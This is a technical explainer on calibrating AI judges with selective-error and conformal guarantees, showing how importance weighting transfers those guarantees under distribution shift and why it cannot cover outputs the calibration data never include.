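# Why importance weighting cannot restore an AI judge's guarantee for outputs its calibration data do not cover

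## What a calibrated judge guarantees

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. It may pick the better of two answers to a prompt or decide whether a single answer is correct. Developers use AI judges to compare systems, rank them on leaderboards and provide the preference signal in training, because human labels cost too much at that scale. Judges make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence, and have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

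Since 2024, several research groups have attached statistical guarantees to AI judges' verdicts. A developer collects a modest set of human-labelled outputs (the calibration set), checks how often the judge disagrees with the humans, and lets the judge abstain when it is unsure. With the right confidence cut-off, the rate of disagreement among the remaining verdicts stays below a level chosen in advance. This works for new outputs that come from the same source as the calibration set. Optimizing the model being judged changes its outputs. The usual statistical repair is importance weighting, which weights each calibration label by how much more or less likely its output has become. Whether this repair can work depends on what was originally guaranteed.

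### Confidence, threshold, abstention

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed the version that most later work extends or disputes. Their judge reads a query with two answers, picks the better answer, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely humans are to agree with its verdict. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge abstains, and the case can go to a stronger model or to a person.

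Two numbers describe such a judge. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs on which it gives a verdict instead of abstaining. The selective error is the rate of disagreement with humans among those verdicts only. (Jung and colleagues call the acceptance rate "coverage", as many papers do. Conformal prediction, described below, uses that word for something else, and the two are easy to mix up.)

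The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model puts on its chosen answer. Jung and colleagues found this score overconfident even with GPT-4-turbo. Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, prompts the model several times, each time with a few labelled examples from a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4-turbo judging a set of summaries, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.196 to 0.039. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but a better score lets the judge abstain less often.

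### How the procedure picks a threshold

The running example is a single judge with 500 calibration labels. The developer tolerates a selective error of up to 10% (alpha = 0.10) and accepts a 10% chance that calibration fails to keep the error within that limit (delta = 0.10).

Suppose 200 of the 500 calibration outputs have a confidence of at least 0.9, and the judge disagrees with the human label on 14 of those 200. The observed disagreement rate is 7%, but a somewhat higher true rate could have produced the same count by chance. The procedure therefore computes the largest true rate at which the probability of 14 or fewer disagreements out of 200 is still at least delta. This is the exact binomial upper bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Here it is just under 10%, because a true rate of exactly 10% would produce 14 or fewer disagreements with a probability of about 9.3%. With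 15 disagreements, the corresponding probability rises to about 14%, the bound exceeds 10%, and the threshold fails.

The same arithmetic, for alpha and delta both at 0.10, gives the following allowances.

| Calibration labels above the threshold | Most disagreements that still pass | Observed disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 38 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 14 | 7.0% |
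| 300 | 22 | 7.3% |

With fewer than 22 labels above the threshold, nothing passes, even if the judge agrees with every label. Each additional label narrows the gap between the performance the developer observes and the performance they can claim.

The developer wants the most lenient threshold that is still safe, so Jung and colleagues test a list of thresholds in a fixed order, from strict (0.999, say) to lenient, and stop when the upper bound first exceeds alpha. The judge uses the last threshold that passes. A threshold of 0.999 might have only ten labels above it and fail at once, ending the test, so the list has to begin low enough that at least 22 labels lie above the first threshold.

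Testing many thresholds on the same labels normally raises the chance of choosing a bad one that passed by luck. The fixed order prevents this increase. Suppose some thresholds on the list have a true selective error above 10%. Going from strict to lenient, the procedure reaches the strictest of these bad thresholds before the others, and it can end on a bad threshold only if that one passes. The binomial bound keeps the chance of this at or below delta, so delta does not need to be divided among the thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same bound but searches freely over pairs of thresholds for the pair that accepts the most. It also reports a more cautious variant that divides delta by the number of pairs.

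The guarantee that results has two layers. With probability at least 1 − delta over the random draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies

Pr(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ̂) ≥ 1 − alpha.

"Human label" means the majority label where several people rated the same pair. Alpha limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, and delta limits how often calibration fails to keep that rate within alpha. For up to one calibration set in ten, the selective error may exceed alpha, and the theorem does not limit by how much. Nobody can tell from a calibration set alone whether it is one of these.

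The probability is also an average over all accepted outputs. A judge with a selective error of 8% can be near-perfect on recipes and very poor on tax law, provided recipes make up enough of the accepted outputs.

### The result on summaries

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts in which people chose between two summaries of each post. They used 500 calibration labels, a target agreement of 90% and delta = 0.1, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. On average, the method accepted 55.7% of the test cases. Agreement with humans on the accepted cases reached the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits, close to the 90% that delta = 0.1 requires.

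GPT-4-turbo without abstention met the target in none of the 1,000 splits. When the researchers took its confidence at face value and accepted every verdict with a score of 0.9 or more, it gave verdicts on 89.6% of cases and met the target in 42.0% of splits. The most informative baseline set the threshold using the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound. With GPT-4-turbo, this baseline accepted 57.7% of cases, about as many as the full method, but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

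The 55.7% acceptance rate comes from a cascade of three judges, so it is not an estimate for the single judge in the running example. Mistral-7B evaluates each case first, GPT-3.5-turbo gets the cases Mistral-7B abstains on, and GPT-4-turbo gets those that both abstain on. The procedure sets a separate threshold for each judge, using the calibration cases that earlier judges left undecided. To keep the overall chance of failure at 10%, it gives each judge a third of delta. This raises the minimum number of labels needed, even if a judge makes no errors on them, from 22 to 33.

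The same procedure did less well when Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* with newer judges, 500 labels, delta = 0.1 and a target agreement of 85%. On TL;DR, it met the target in 73.6% of splits with one cascade and 59.0% with another, when in theory it should have done so in about 90% or more. Calibration and test cases came from random splits of the same data, so a shift between the two is not the obvious explanation. Jin and colleagues point to the assumption that agreement with humans rises with confidence, and they show cases in which it does not.

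That diagnosis seems only partly right. The fixed-order argument above does not require agreement to rise with confidence. If agreement dips somewhere, the procedure stops early and the judge accepts less than it could, but the guarantee still holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents essentially the same procedure as a way to handle accuracy that does not change steadily with the threshold. Some of the shortfall could come from how success is measured. A success means that measured agreement on a finite test set reached the target, and a judge whose true selective error is slightly below the limit will sometimes measure slightly above it. This alone seems unlikely to produce 59.0%. The rerun is evidence that an implementation can miss its nominal rate even under favorable conditions, but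 not that the theorem is wrong.

### Conformal prediction and its different promise

The other common route to a guarantee is conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of labels instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the simplest form, which applies directly to the running example. Each of the 500 calibration outputs gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the judge gave to the verdict the human chose, so the score is high when the judge was badly wrong. The cut-off is the 451st smallest score (501 × 0.9 is 450.9, rounded up). For a new output, the method computes the score of each possible verdict and keeps every verdict whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

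Suppose the cut-off is 0.75. If the judge puts 0.9 on answer A and 0.1 on answer B, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and only A stays in the set. If it puts 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and both stay. A set containing both verdicts rules nothing out, so in practice it amounts to an abstention. With a low cut-off, the set can also be empty, which usually marks an unfamiliar case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out the natural operating rule, which is to act on a set with exactly one label and send everything else to a human.

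Conformal prediction controls coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the human label. In the running example, coverage is at least 90% and, if no scores are tied, at most 90.2%. This probability is an average over both calibration sets and new outputs, so the guarantee has no delta.

A judge with 90% coverage can be wrong in more than 10% of the cases where it gives a single verdict. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Classification with Reject Option*. With two possible labels, a set that holds both is always correct and an empty set is always an error, so the errors that matter to a user can be concentrated in the single-label sets. Suppose that, of 1,000 new outputs, 600 get both verdicts and 400 get one. If 100 of those 400 single verdicts are wrong, coverage is exactly the promised 90%, but the selective error, which is the share of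 single verdicts that are wrong, is 25%.

A developer might also make the opposite mistake of representing abstention as an empty prediction set and then requiring 90% coverage. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out that when a predictor can output at most one label, the coverage requirement counts abstentions together with errors. The TL;DR cascade would fail this requirement even with no errors, because it abstained on more than 44% of cases.

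A coverage guarantee can also be easy to meet and of little use. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) built conformal sets around the 1-to-5 scores that four language models gave to summaries. For fluency, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and a 90% target, the sets contained the human score 99.5% of the time, but they included an average of 4.99 of the five possible scores. Gupta and Kumar suggest sending a summary to human annotators when its set contains all five scores. This is sensible, but for fluency it would send nearly every summary to humans.

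*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a conformal method to control selective error directly for judges that compare two answers. At alpha = 0.10, its rule computes a total for each threshold from the accepted calibration cases, subtracting 0.10 each time judge and human agree and adding 0.90 each time they disagree. It then picks the most lenient threshold with a total of −1 or lower. If none qualifies, the judge abstains on everything. Ten accepted labels without a disagreement are enough, compared with 22 under the binomial bound. With 200 accepted labels, the rule allows 19 disagreements, while the binomial bound allows 14.

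The slack comes from the weaker guarantee in *SCOPE*, which bounds expected errors divided by expected acceptances, with both averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. In its experiments the selective error averaged 0.097 to 0.099 against a limit of 0.10, so many calibration sets presumably gave errors above the limit. Jung and colleagues chose the stricter form because a developer has only one calibration set, and the running example uses it too.

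### Where the single distribution comes in

The calibration set is drawn from the calibration distribution, P, which depends on how often each prompt appears and which model, or mix of models, answers the prompts. The outputs that the judge must now assess are drawn from the target distribution, Q. Every guarantee described so far assumes that P and Q are the same.

The binomial procedure relies on this at two points. First, the count of disagreements follows a binomial distribution only if the calibration cases are independent draws from one source, each with the same chance of ending in a disagreement once it has passed the threshold. Selecting cases by confidence preserves this condition because, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* explains, whether a case passes depends only on the case itself, so the accepted cases are still independent draws, now from the accepted part of P. The condition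 concerns only the calibration data, so nothing that happens later affects it. Second, the procedure bounds the selective error under P, but the developer treats this as a bound on the error of new verdicts, which is legitimate only if Q equals P.

Conformal prediction requires only a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The running example has 501 scores, 500 old and one new, and the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 501. Its chance of being among the lowest 451 is therefore 451/501, or just over 90%, which completes the proof. If the new output comes from a different source than the calibration cases, its score may tend to rank high, and the 451/501 figure no longer applies.

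A change in the proportions of different kinds of output can alone break the binomial guarantee. Suppose half of the accepted outputs under P are short factual answers, where the judge disagrees with humans 2% of the time, and half are long arguments, where it disagrees 14% of the time. The selective error is 8%, within the limit. If long arguments come to make up nine tenths of the accepted outputs, the selective error rises to 12.8%, above the limit, even though the judge is no worse at either kind.

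Jung and colleagues state the assumption openly. They note that developers often have calibration outputs only from known models and must then judge unknown ones, and they ran a separate test on models absent from the calibration data. The procedure cannot detect such a change because the developer fixes the threshold and its upper bound before the first target output arrives, so neither would change in the example with the long arguments.

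## How importance weighting transfers the guarantee

In the example with the long arguments, the selective error rose from 8% to 12.8% only because the mix of outputs changed. A developer can predict this rise from the calibration set because it shows how often the judge errs on each kind of output, and only the proportions are out of date. Importance weighting corrects the proportions without new human labels.

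### An average under Q is a weighted average under P

If the judge accepts the same share of short answers as of long arguments, the accepted outputs have the same mix as all outputs. Then 1,000 accepted outputs from P consist of 500 short answers with 10 disagreements and 500 long arguments with 70.

These labels are enough to work out the selective error under Q. Short answers fell from 50% to 10% of outputs, so each one gets a weight of 0.2. Long arguments rose from 50% to 90%, so each gets a weight of 1.8. After weighting, the 10 disagreements on short answers count as 2 and the 70 on long arguments count as 126, for a total of 128. The total weight is still 1,000 (500 × 0.2 plus 500 × 1.8), so the selective error under Q is 12.8%.

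The general version needs one line of algebra. Let x stand for a prompt together with its output, let p(x) and q(x) be its densities under P and Q, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be its importance weight. For any quantity h(x), such as the probability that the judge disagrees with the human label on x,

E_Q[h] = Σ q(x)·h(x) = Σ p(x)·(q(x)/p(x))·h(x) = E_P[w·h].

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), which is possible only where p(x) is above zero. Setting h to 1 everywhere shows that the weights average exactly 1 under P. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the identity for any loss function and adds that, for a fixed model, the weighted average over a finite sample from P is an unbiased estimate of the average under Q.

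When two policies answer the same prompts, the frequency of each prompt cancels, so w is the probability of the output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Any particular long text has a tiny probability under both policies, but w depends only on the ratio. A text with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ under the new policy and 10⁻⁴⁰ under the old one has a weight of 3.

### Weighted conformal prediction

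*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) built this identity into conformal prediction. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels given an input unchanged. With 500 calibration labels and a 90% target, the method handles a new output as follows.

1. Score each calibration output as in the unweighted method: one minus the probability that the judge gave to the humans' verdict.
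2. Compute the importance weight of each calibration output and of the new output.
3. Divide each of the 501 weights by their sum. The resulting shares add up to 1.
4. Place each calibration output's share at its score, and place the new output's share at infinity.
5. Starting from the lowest score, add up the shares until they reach 0.90. The score at which this happens is the cut-off.
6. Keep every verdict on the new output whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

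If all the weights are equal, each share is 1/501, the running sum reaches 0.90 at the 451st score, and the procedure is the same as the ordinary method. The weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 3.

Suppose 250 of the calibration outputs are short answers and 250 are long arguments, and the unweighted cut-off is 0.75. Of the 49 scores above it, 5 are for short answers and 44 are for long arguments. This cut-off would cover about 84% of cases under Q. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, and a long argument as the new output, the weights sum to 501.8, and at most 50.18 of that total may lie above the cut-off. The new output takes up 1.8 and the 5 short answers take up 1.0, so the rest can include only 26 long arguments instead of 44. The cut-off therefore rises to the 27th-highest score among the long arguments, say 0.88. If the judge puts 0.85 on answer A and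 0.15 on answer B, their scores are 0.15 and 0.85. The old cut-off keeps only A, but the new one keeps both verdicts, so the judge in effect abstains.

The cut-off depends on the weight of the new output. For a new short answer, it would drop to the 28th-highest score among the long arguments, because only 0.2 of weight is placed at infinity for that answer. If an output's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, its cut-off is infinite and its set contains every verdict.

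The proof resembles the one for the unweighted method. It treats all 501 cases, with their labels, as a shuffled pile. If case i is the new one, it came from Q and the other 500 came from P, so the pile's density is the product of all 501 values of p, multiplied by w(x_i). The product of the p values is the same whichever case is new, so the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to its weight and equals its share from step 3. (In the unweighted proof, this probability is 1/501 for every case.) The new case's score is therefore at or below the pile's weighted 90% point with a probability of at least 90%. This is true for every possible pile, so it is also true on average.

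Nobody has labelled the new case, so the developer does not know its true score and uses infinity instead. This does not weaken the guarantee. If the true score is above the 90% point, replacing it with infinity does not move that point. If the true score is at or below the 90% point, replacing it cannot lower the cut-off, so the true verdict stays in the set.

Importance weighting does not preserve the unweighted method's upper limit on coverage. Without ties, ordinary coverage with 500 labels is at most 90.2%, because each case adds only 1/501 to the running sum. With weights, one heavy case can carry the sum from well below 0.90 to well above it, so Tibshirani and colleagues found no useful upper limit without further conditions on the weights. Li (2026) proves in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that randomization removes the excess coverage. The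 proof lays the cases' shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with the highest score first, and picks a uniformly random point within the new case's stretch. Each case is the new one with a probability equal to the length of its stretch, so the point is uniform over the whole line. A rule that keeps the true verdict whenever the point lies beyond 0.10 therefore has a coverage of exactly 90%.

### The airfoil experiment

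Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each with five features. In each of 5,000 trials, they used a random quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, another quarter for calibration and the remaining half for testing. They produced the shift by resampling the test half with probabilities that rose or fell exponentially with two of the features, so they knew the true weights. The target coverage was 90%.

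| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues traced this to a smaller effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the judge example, 250 weights of 0.2 and 250 of 1.8 give 500² / 820, so the 500 labels are equivalent to about 305 equally weighted ones. For the airfoil data, the researchers reran the unweighted method on unshifted data, reducing the number of calibration points in each trial to the effective sample size. The spread in coverage closely matched that of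 the weighted method, so the smaller effective sample size accounts for the extra variation.

The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, which the design ensured. Every shifted point was resampled from the original data, so Q could not contain anything that P did not cover. The weights were also easy to estimate because the data had only five features.

The 90.8% is an average over trials. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, measured how often the cut-off from a single calibration set misses its coverage target. In simulations where a rare subgroup became about 21 times as common, the weighted cut-off missed its 95% target for 52–60% of calibration sets. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage only on average, but it means weighted conformal prediction cannot replace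 the stricter guarantee in the running example.

### The condition for selective error

Selective error is a ratio of wrong verdicts to all verdicts, and a shift changes both. Let A be 1 if the judge accepts an output and 0 if it abstains, and let E be 1 if its verdict disagrees with the human label and 0 otherwise. The developer wants a threshold for which

E_Q[A·E] / E_Q[A] ≤ alpha.

As long as the judge accepts something, the denominator is positive. Multiplying both sides by it and collecting the terms gives E_Q[A·(E − alpha)] ≤ 0. The identity then turns this into a statement about the calibration distribution:

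E_P[w·A·(E − alpha)] ≤ 0.

The selective error under Q is within the limit exactly when this weighted average is zero or below. On a calibration set, the equivalent quantity is the running total from *SCOPE* with each entry multiplied by its weight, w. At alpha = 0.10, a disagreement adds 0.90·w and an agreement subtracts 0.10·w. For the 1,000 accepted outputs from P, the unweighted total is 80 − 100 = −20, which is within the limit. The weighted total is 128 − 100 = +28, so the threshold fails. If every weight is off by the same factor, the sign of the total doesn't change, so that error is harmless here too.

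In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) credit earlier work on data without a shift with replacing a ratio with a single average. This step matters because weighted conformal theory does not apply directly to selective error. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends weighted conformal prediction to any monotone risk, meaning one that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Selective error can move in both directions, because a stricter threshold can remove more correct verdicts than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers non-monotone risks for a finite list of thresholds if the weights have an upper bound.

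### Certifying the condition from a finite sample

A weighted total below zero on 500 labels could be luck, so the developer again needs an allowance for chance. Both established ways to provide it require a number B that no weight exceeds.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use rejection sampling, which turns draws from P into draws from Q by discarding some of them. For each calibration label, the developer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the label if the number is at most w/B. The surviving outputs have a density proportional to p(x)·w(x), which is q(x). Their labels are therefore independent draws from Q, as if human raters had labelled the new policy's outputs, and the developer applies the exact binomial bound to them as before. Park and colleagues prove this for prediction sets, but the argument also applies to a judge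 that abstains, since the binomial procedure requires only independent draws from the target distribution.

On average, n/B of the n labels survive. In the judge example, B is 1.8, so all of the long arguments and an average of one in nine short answers survive, which leaves about 278 of the 500 labels. If a single rare kind of output had a weight of 50, B would rise to 50 and about 10 labels would survive.

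The result also depends on the random numbers used in rejection sampling. Pournaderi held a calibration set of 5,000 labels fixed and repeated the sampling 300 times. With B = 4 and a 95% target, coverage ranged from 94.4% to 96.9%. With B = 21, it ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%. Delta covers this randomness only if the developer draws the numbers once. Redrawing them until a lenient threshold passes voids the guarantee.

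The alternative, weighted learn-then-test, keeps every label. Almeida and colleagues (2025) introduced it, and Pournaderi describes how it works. For each threshold, the original learn-then-test method tests the hypothesis that the error is above alpha, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. Jung and colleagues use a version that tests the thresholds in a fixed order. Almeida and colleagues test the weighted loss instead of the plain count of errors. Their theorem also covers error rates within a selected group, and Liu and colleagues point out that when the group is the accepted outputs, this rate is exactly the selective error.

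Weighted losses do not follow a binomial distribution, so Almeida and colleagues use a betting argument instead. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes an amount s on each calibration label in turn. If judge and human agree on an accepted output, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + 0.10·s·w. If they disagree, it is multiplied by 1 − 0.90·s·w. If the judge abstains, the money stays the same. When the selective error under Q is above 10%, these bets lose money on average, and the probability that the bettor ever reaches 10 units is at most 1 in 10. Reaching 10 units therefore certifies the threshold at delta = 0.10.

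Without a shift, the largest stake that cannot put the bettor in debt is 1/0.9. Each agreement then multiplies the money by 10/9, and 22 agreements in a row bring it past 10. The binomial bound also requires at least 22. But at that stake a single disagreement loses all the money, so in practice the bettor stakes less. With weights, the largest safe stake is 1/(0.9·B), so a high B slows the growth even if most labels have modest weights. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) controls selective error under covariate shift with weighted e-values, which are the same general kind of quantity as the bettor's money.

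The method that keeps every label does not always do better. Pournaderi compared rejection sampling with weighted learn-then-test, which keeps every label, on numerical predictions, where a better method gives narrower prediction sets. With B = 21, 5,000 labels and delta = 0.05, rejection sampling kept only about 240 labels, and its sets were 18% wider than those of a weighted cut-off with no allowance for luck. Two versions of weighted learn-then-test gave sets that were 27% and 44% wider than the same baseline. With 20,000 labels, the three figures shrank to 8%, 11% and 9%. Both versions relied on general inequalities for averages of bounded quantities, which are looser than the exact binomial bound. Pournaderi did not run the betting version, which may be tighter.

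### Three premises

Every result above assumes that Q puts no mass where P has none. Tibshirani and colleagues state this assumption in their theorem as "absolute continuity" of Q with respect to P. The assumption permits the division by p(x) in the identity. Without it, the weighted average leaves out the part of Q where P has no mass.

The distribution of human labels for a given output must also stay the same. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time under P, they must do so 70% of the time for the same pair under Q. New raters, new instructions, or anything the raters see that is not part of x can break this assumption. When x is the full prompt and output, the assumption is fairly modest, because it concerns only how people react to the same text.

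The assumption becomes much stronger when the developer computes weights for broad kinds of output, as in the judge example. The weights of 0.2 and 1.8 are correct only if the long arguments under Q resemble those under P. If the new policy writes longer and more persuasive arguments with subtler mistakes, the judge's error rate on long arguments may no longer be 14%, and reweighting short against long arguments will not reveal the change. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this shortcut is valid when the distribution of some simple feature changes but the distribution of everything else given that feature does not. The weight of a full text then equals the weight of its kind.

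Finally, the developer must know the weights or estimate them well. Knowing them exactly is more realistic for language models than for most data, because a developer with access to both policies can compute the probability each assigns to an output and take the ratio. If P is a mix of several models, its density is the average of the models' densities, weighted by how often each contributed.

Without such access, the developer can train a classifier to tell unlabelled outputs of Q from those of P. An output's weight is proportional to the odds the classifier gives that it came from Q. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated their weights this way. Park and colleagues allow for estimation error by giving each weight an interval instead of a single value and guarding against the worst combination of weights within those intervals. In tests on nine shifts between image collections, their method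 stayed within a 10% error limit on all nine, while existing methods did not.

Rejection sampling and weighted learn-then-test also need the bound B. The largest weight in the calibration set cannot replace it because, as Pournaderi notes, the sample may have missed an output with a larger weight. Weighted conformal prediction works without B, even if the weights have no upper limit.

### A mild shift that the correction handles

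Suppose the model stays the same and only its users change. Half of them used to ask for a quick fact and half for an argument, and now nine in ten ask for an argument. The prompts within each group are the same sort as before, so every output the judge will now see could have appeared in the calibration set. The same raters work under the same instructions. A large unlabelled sample of the new traffic gives the new proportions almost exactly, and dividing them by the old ones gives weights of 0.2 for quick facts and 1.8 for arguments. All three premises therefore hold. A light update that only made the model argue at length more often, by the same amount, would give the same weights.

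The developer has 500 calibration labels, 250 for each kind of output, and alpha and delta are both 0.10. The list contains only two thresholds to keep the example short.

| Threshold | Accepted labels (short, long) | Disagreements (short, long) | Observed error, unweighted | Observed error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 125, 125 | 1, 6 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 200, 200 | 3, 28 | 7.8% | 12.8% |

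Without weights, both thresholds pass. For the more lenient one, 31 disagreements out of 400 give an upper bound just under 10%. The judge would use the 0.8 threshold, accept 80% of the new traffic and disagree with humans on nearly 13% of what it accepts, while the developer would believe the error was below 10%.

Rejection sampling keeps all the long arguments and about one short answer in nine. At a threshold of 0.9, this leaves about 139 accepted labels with 6 disagreements, assuming that the single disagreement on a short answer is among the discarded labels. The upper bound is about 7.5%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, it leaves about 222 accepted labels with 28 disagreements, an observed rate of 12.6%, and the threshold fails. The betting test gives the same result at both thresholds. With a fixed stake of 0.3, 1 unit grows to about 19 on the labels at 0.9, above the required 10,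 and shrinks to nearly zero on the labels at 0.8.

The judge therefore uses a threshold of 0.9, and its guarantee now holds for Q instead of P, without any new human labels. The acceptance rate falls from 80% to 50%, though a finer list of thresholds would probably recover some of that loss.

Pournaderi's simulations suggest that the statistical loss from a mild shift is small more generally. With B = 4, a 95% target and delta = 0.05, rejection sampling gave prediction sets that were about 5% wider with 5,000 labels, and about 3% wider with 20,000, than those from a weighted cut-off that made no allowance for chance. Rejection sampling's failure rate did not exceed delta, within the simulation's precision.

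## Outputs with no calibration density

In the mild shift, every output the judge evaluates could also have appeared in the calibration set. Now suppose the new policy uses a format the old one never used. The old policy's outputs are half short answers and half long arguments. The new policy's outputs are 10% short answers, 50% long arguments and 40% answers built around a table of figures. The calibration set has no labels for table-based answers, and a larger sample from the old policy would not add any.

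### Support and missing mass

The weighted guarantee requires absolute continuity, meaning that every set of outputs with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. The tables violate this condition because they have zero probability under P but positive probability under Q, so their weight would be a positive number divided by zero.

Outputs inside P's support are reachable here, and those outside it are unreachable. The missing mass, m, is the probability that Q gives to unreachable outputs, which is 0.40 in the example. Any average under Q splits into two sums:

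E_Q[h] = Σ_reachable q(x)·h(x) + Σ_unreachable q(x)·h(x).

In the first sum, p(x) is positive, so the developer can multiply and divide by it as before and get E_P[w·h]. The second sum has no counterpart under P. Setting h to 1 everywhere gives

E_P[w] = 1 − m.

The weights therefore average 1 only if the calibration data cover every kind of output the judge will evaluate. In the example, short answers have a weight of 0.2 and long arguments a weight of 1.0, and the average is 0.6.

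Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the same identity for systems such as recommenders, where a developer learns a new policy from logs of an old policy's choices. They use the shortfall from 1 to estimate the missing mass. The estimate converged in their experiments, but their error bound depends on the smallest positive probability that the old policy gives to any action. If that probability is 1%, the bound requires about six million records to place the estimate within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence, and whole texts have far smaller probabilities.

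Rescaling the weights hides the fact that they average less than 1. Weighted conformal prediction divides all weights by their sum, and a classifier estimates them only up to a constant factor. Dividing 0.2 and 1.0 by their average, 0.6, gives 0.33 and 1.67, which average 1. The rescaled weights are correct for a different target, Q restricted to short answers and long arguments.

With exact weights, weighted conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee because the judge in effect abstains on every table. If the 501 shuffled cases in the proof include a table, it must be the new case, so it gets all of the weight. Its cut-off is then infinite, and its prediction set contains both verdicts. However, an estimated weight is usually finite and may be small enough to disable this safeguard.

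A confidence threshold has no such safeguard. In the example, no weight exceeds 1, so rejection sampling with B = 1 keeps about 300 of the 500 labels, 50 for short answers and 250 for long arguments. Suppose the judge accepts 250 of these outputs and disagrees with people on 10 of those 250. The upper bound on the error is about 6%, and the threshold passes. That bound is valid for reachable outputs, but the developer will apply the same threshold to tables, and the judge may be confident about those too.

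### Two worlds with the same calibration data

No procedure, weighted or not, can close this gap using the same labels. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Every human label the developer has is for an output drawn from P.
2. Some of Q's outputs are unreachable.
3. The developer assumes nothing about how people would label unreachable outputs, except that they label a text the same way whichever policy wrote it.
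4. The guarantee has to hold whatever those labels turn out to be.

In two hypothetical worlds, people label reachable outputs identically but label tables differently. They agree with the judge about every table in World A and disagree with it about every table in World B, where they prefer the second answer whenever the judge prefers the first. Both worlds satisfy premise 3, because within each world a text has the same label under P and Q.

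A calibration set contains only reachable outputs, so any given set is equally probable in World A and World B. Everything else the developer can inspect is also the same in both: the new policy's unlabelled outputs, the probabilities under both policies, the importance weights and the judge's confidence. Any procedure that computes a threshold from this material will choose the same threshold in both worlds or, if it uses random numbers, choose each threshold with the same probability. The judge therefore accepts the same tables in both worlds, although all of those verdicts are right in World A and wrong in World B.

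Premise 4 requires the guarantee to hold in World B, so the procedure can accept only as many tables as the error limit would allow if the judge were wrong about all of them. A larger calibration set does not change this, because even five million labels from P would look the same in both worlds.

### How many unreachable outputs the limit allows

Suppose that the judge gives verdicts on reachable outputs that make up 50% of all outputs under Q, and that it disagrees with people on 4% of these, or 2% of all outputs. It abstains on the other reachable outputs, which make up 10% of the total. If the judge also accepts all the tables, which make up the remaining 40%, it gives verdicts on 90% of outputs, and its selective error depends on how often it is wrong about tables.

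| Error rate on unreachable outputs | Selective error if the judge accepts them all |
|---|---|
| 0% (World A) | 2.2% |
| 4% | 4.0% |
| 17.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 24.4% |
| 100% (World B) | 46.7% |

The calibration data are equally compatible with every row.

To respect a 10% limit in World B, the judge has to abstain on most tables. Let u be the share of all outputs that are unreachable and accepted. The condition is

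(0.02 + u) / (0.50 + u) ≤ 0.10,

which gives u ≤ 0.03/0.90, or about 0.033. The judge may accept 3.3 percentage points of the 40, or one table in twelve, and its acceptance rate falls from 90% to about 53%. Delta loosens this slightly, because the procedure may exceed the allowance for up to one calibration set in ten.

Even this allowance provides no assurance about tables. It exists only because the judge does better than required on reachable outputs, and the developer could use it up with coin flips. In practice the allowance is also smaller, because the developer knows only an upper bound on the 4%. If that bound is 6%, the allowance falls to 2.2 points.

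Prediction sets have a similar limit. Even if every set for a reachable output contained the human label, 90% coverage would allow single-verdict sets for at most 10 of the 40 points.

World B is extreme, since people rarely disagree with a competent judge about every output of some kind, but the argument does not require it to be likely. Accepting all tables is safe if the judge's error rate on them is at most 17.5%. The error rate may well be that low, but checking it requires people's labels for tables, and the calibration set contains none.

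### Published impossibility results

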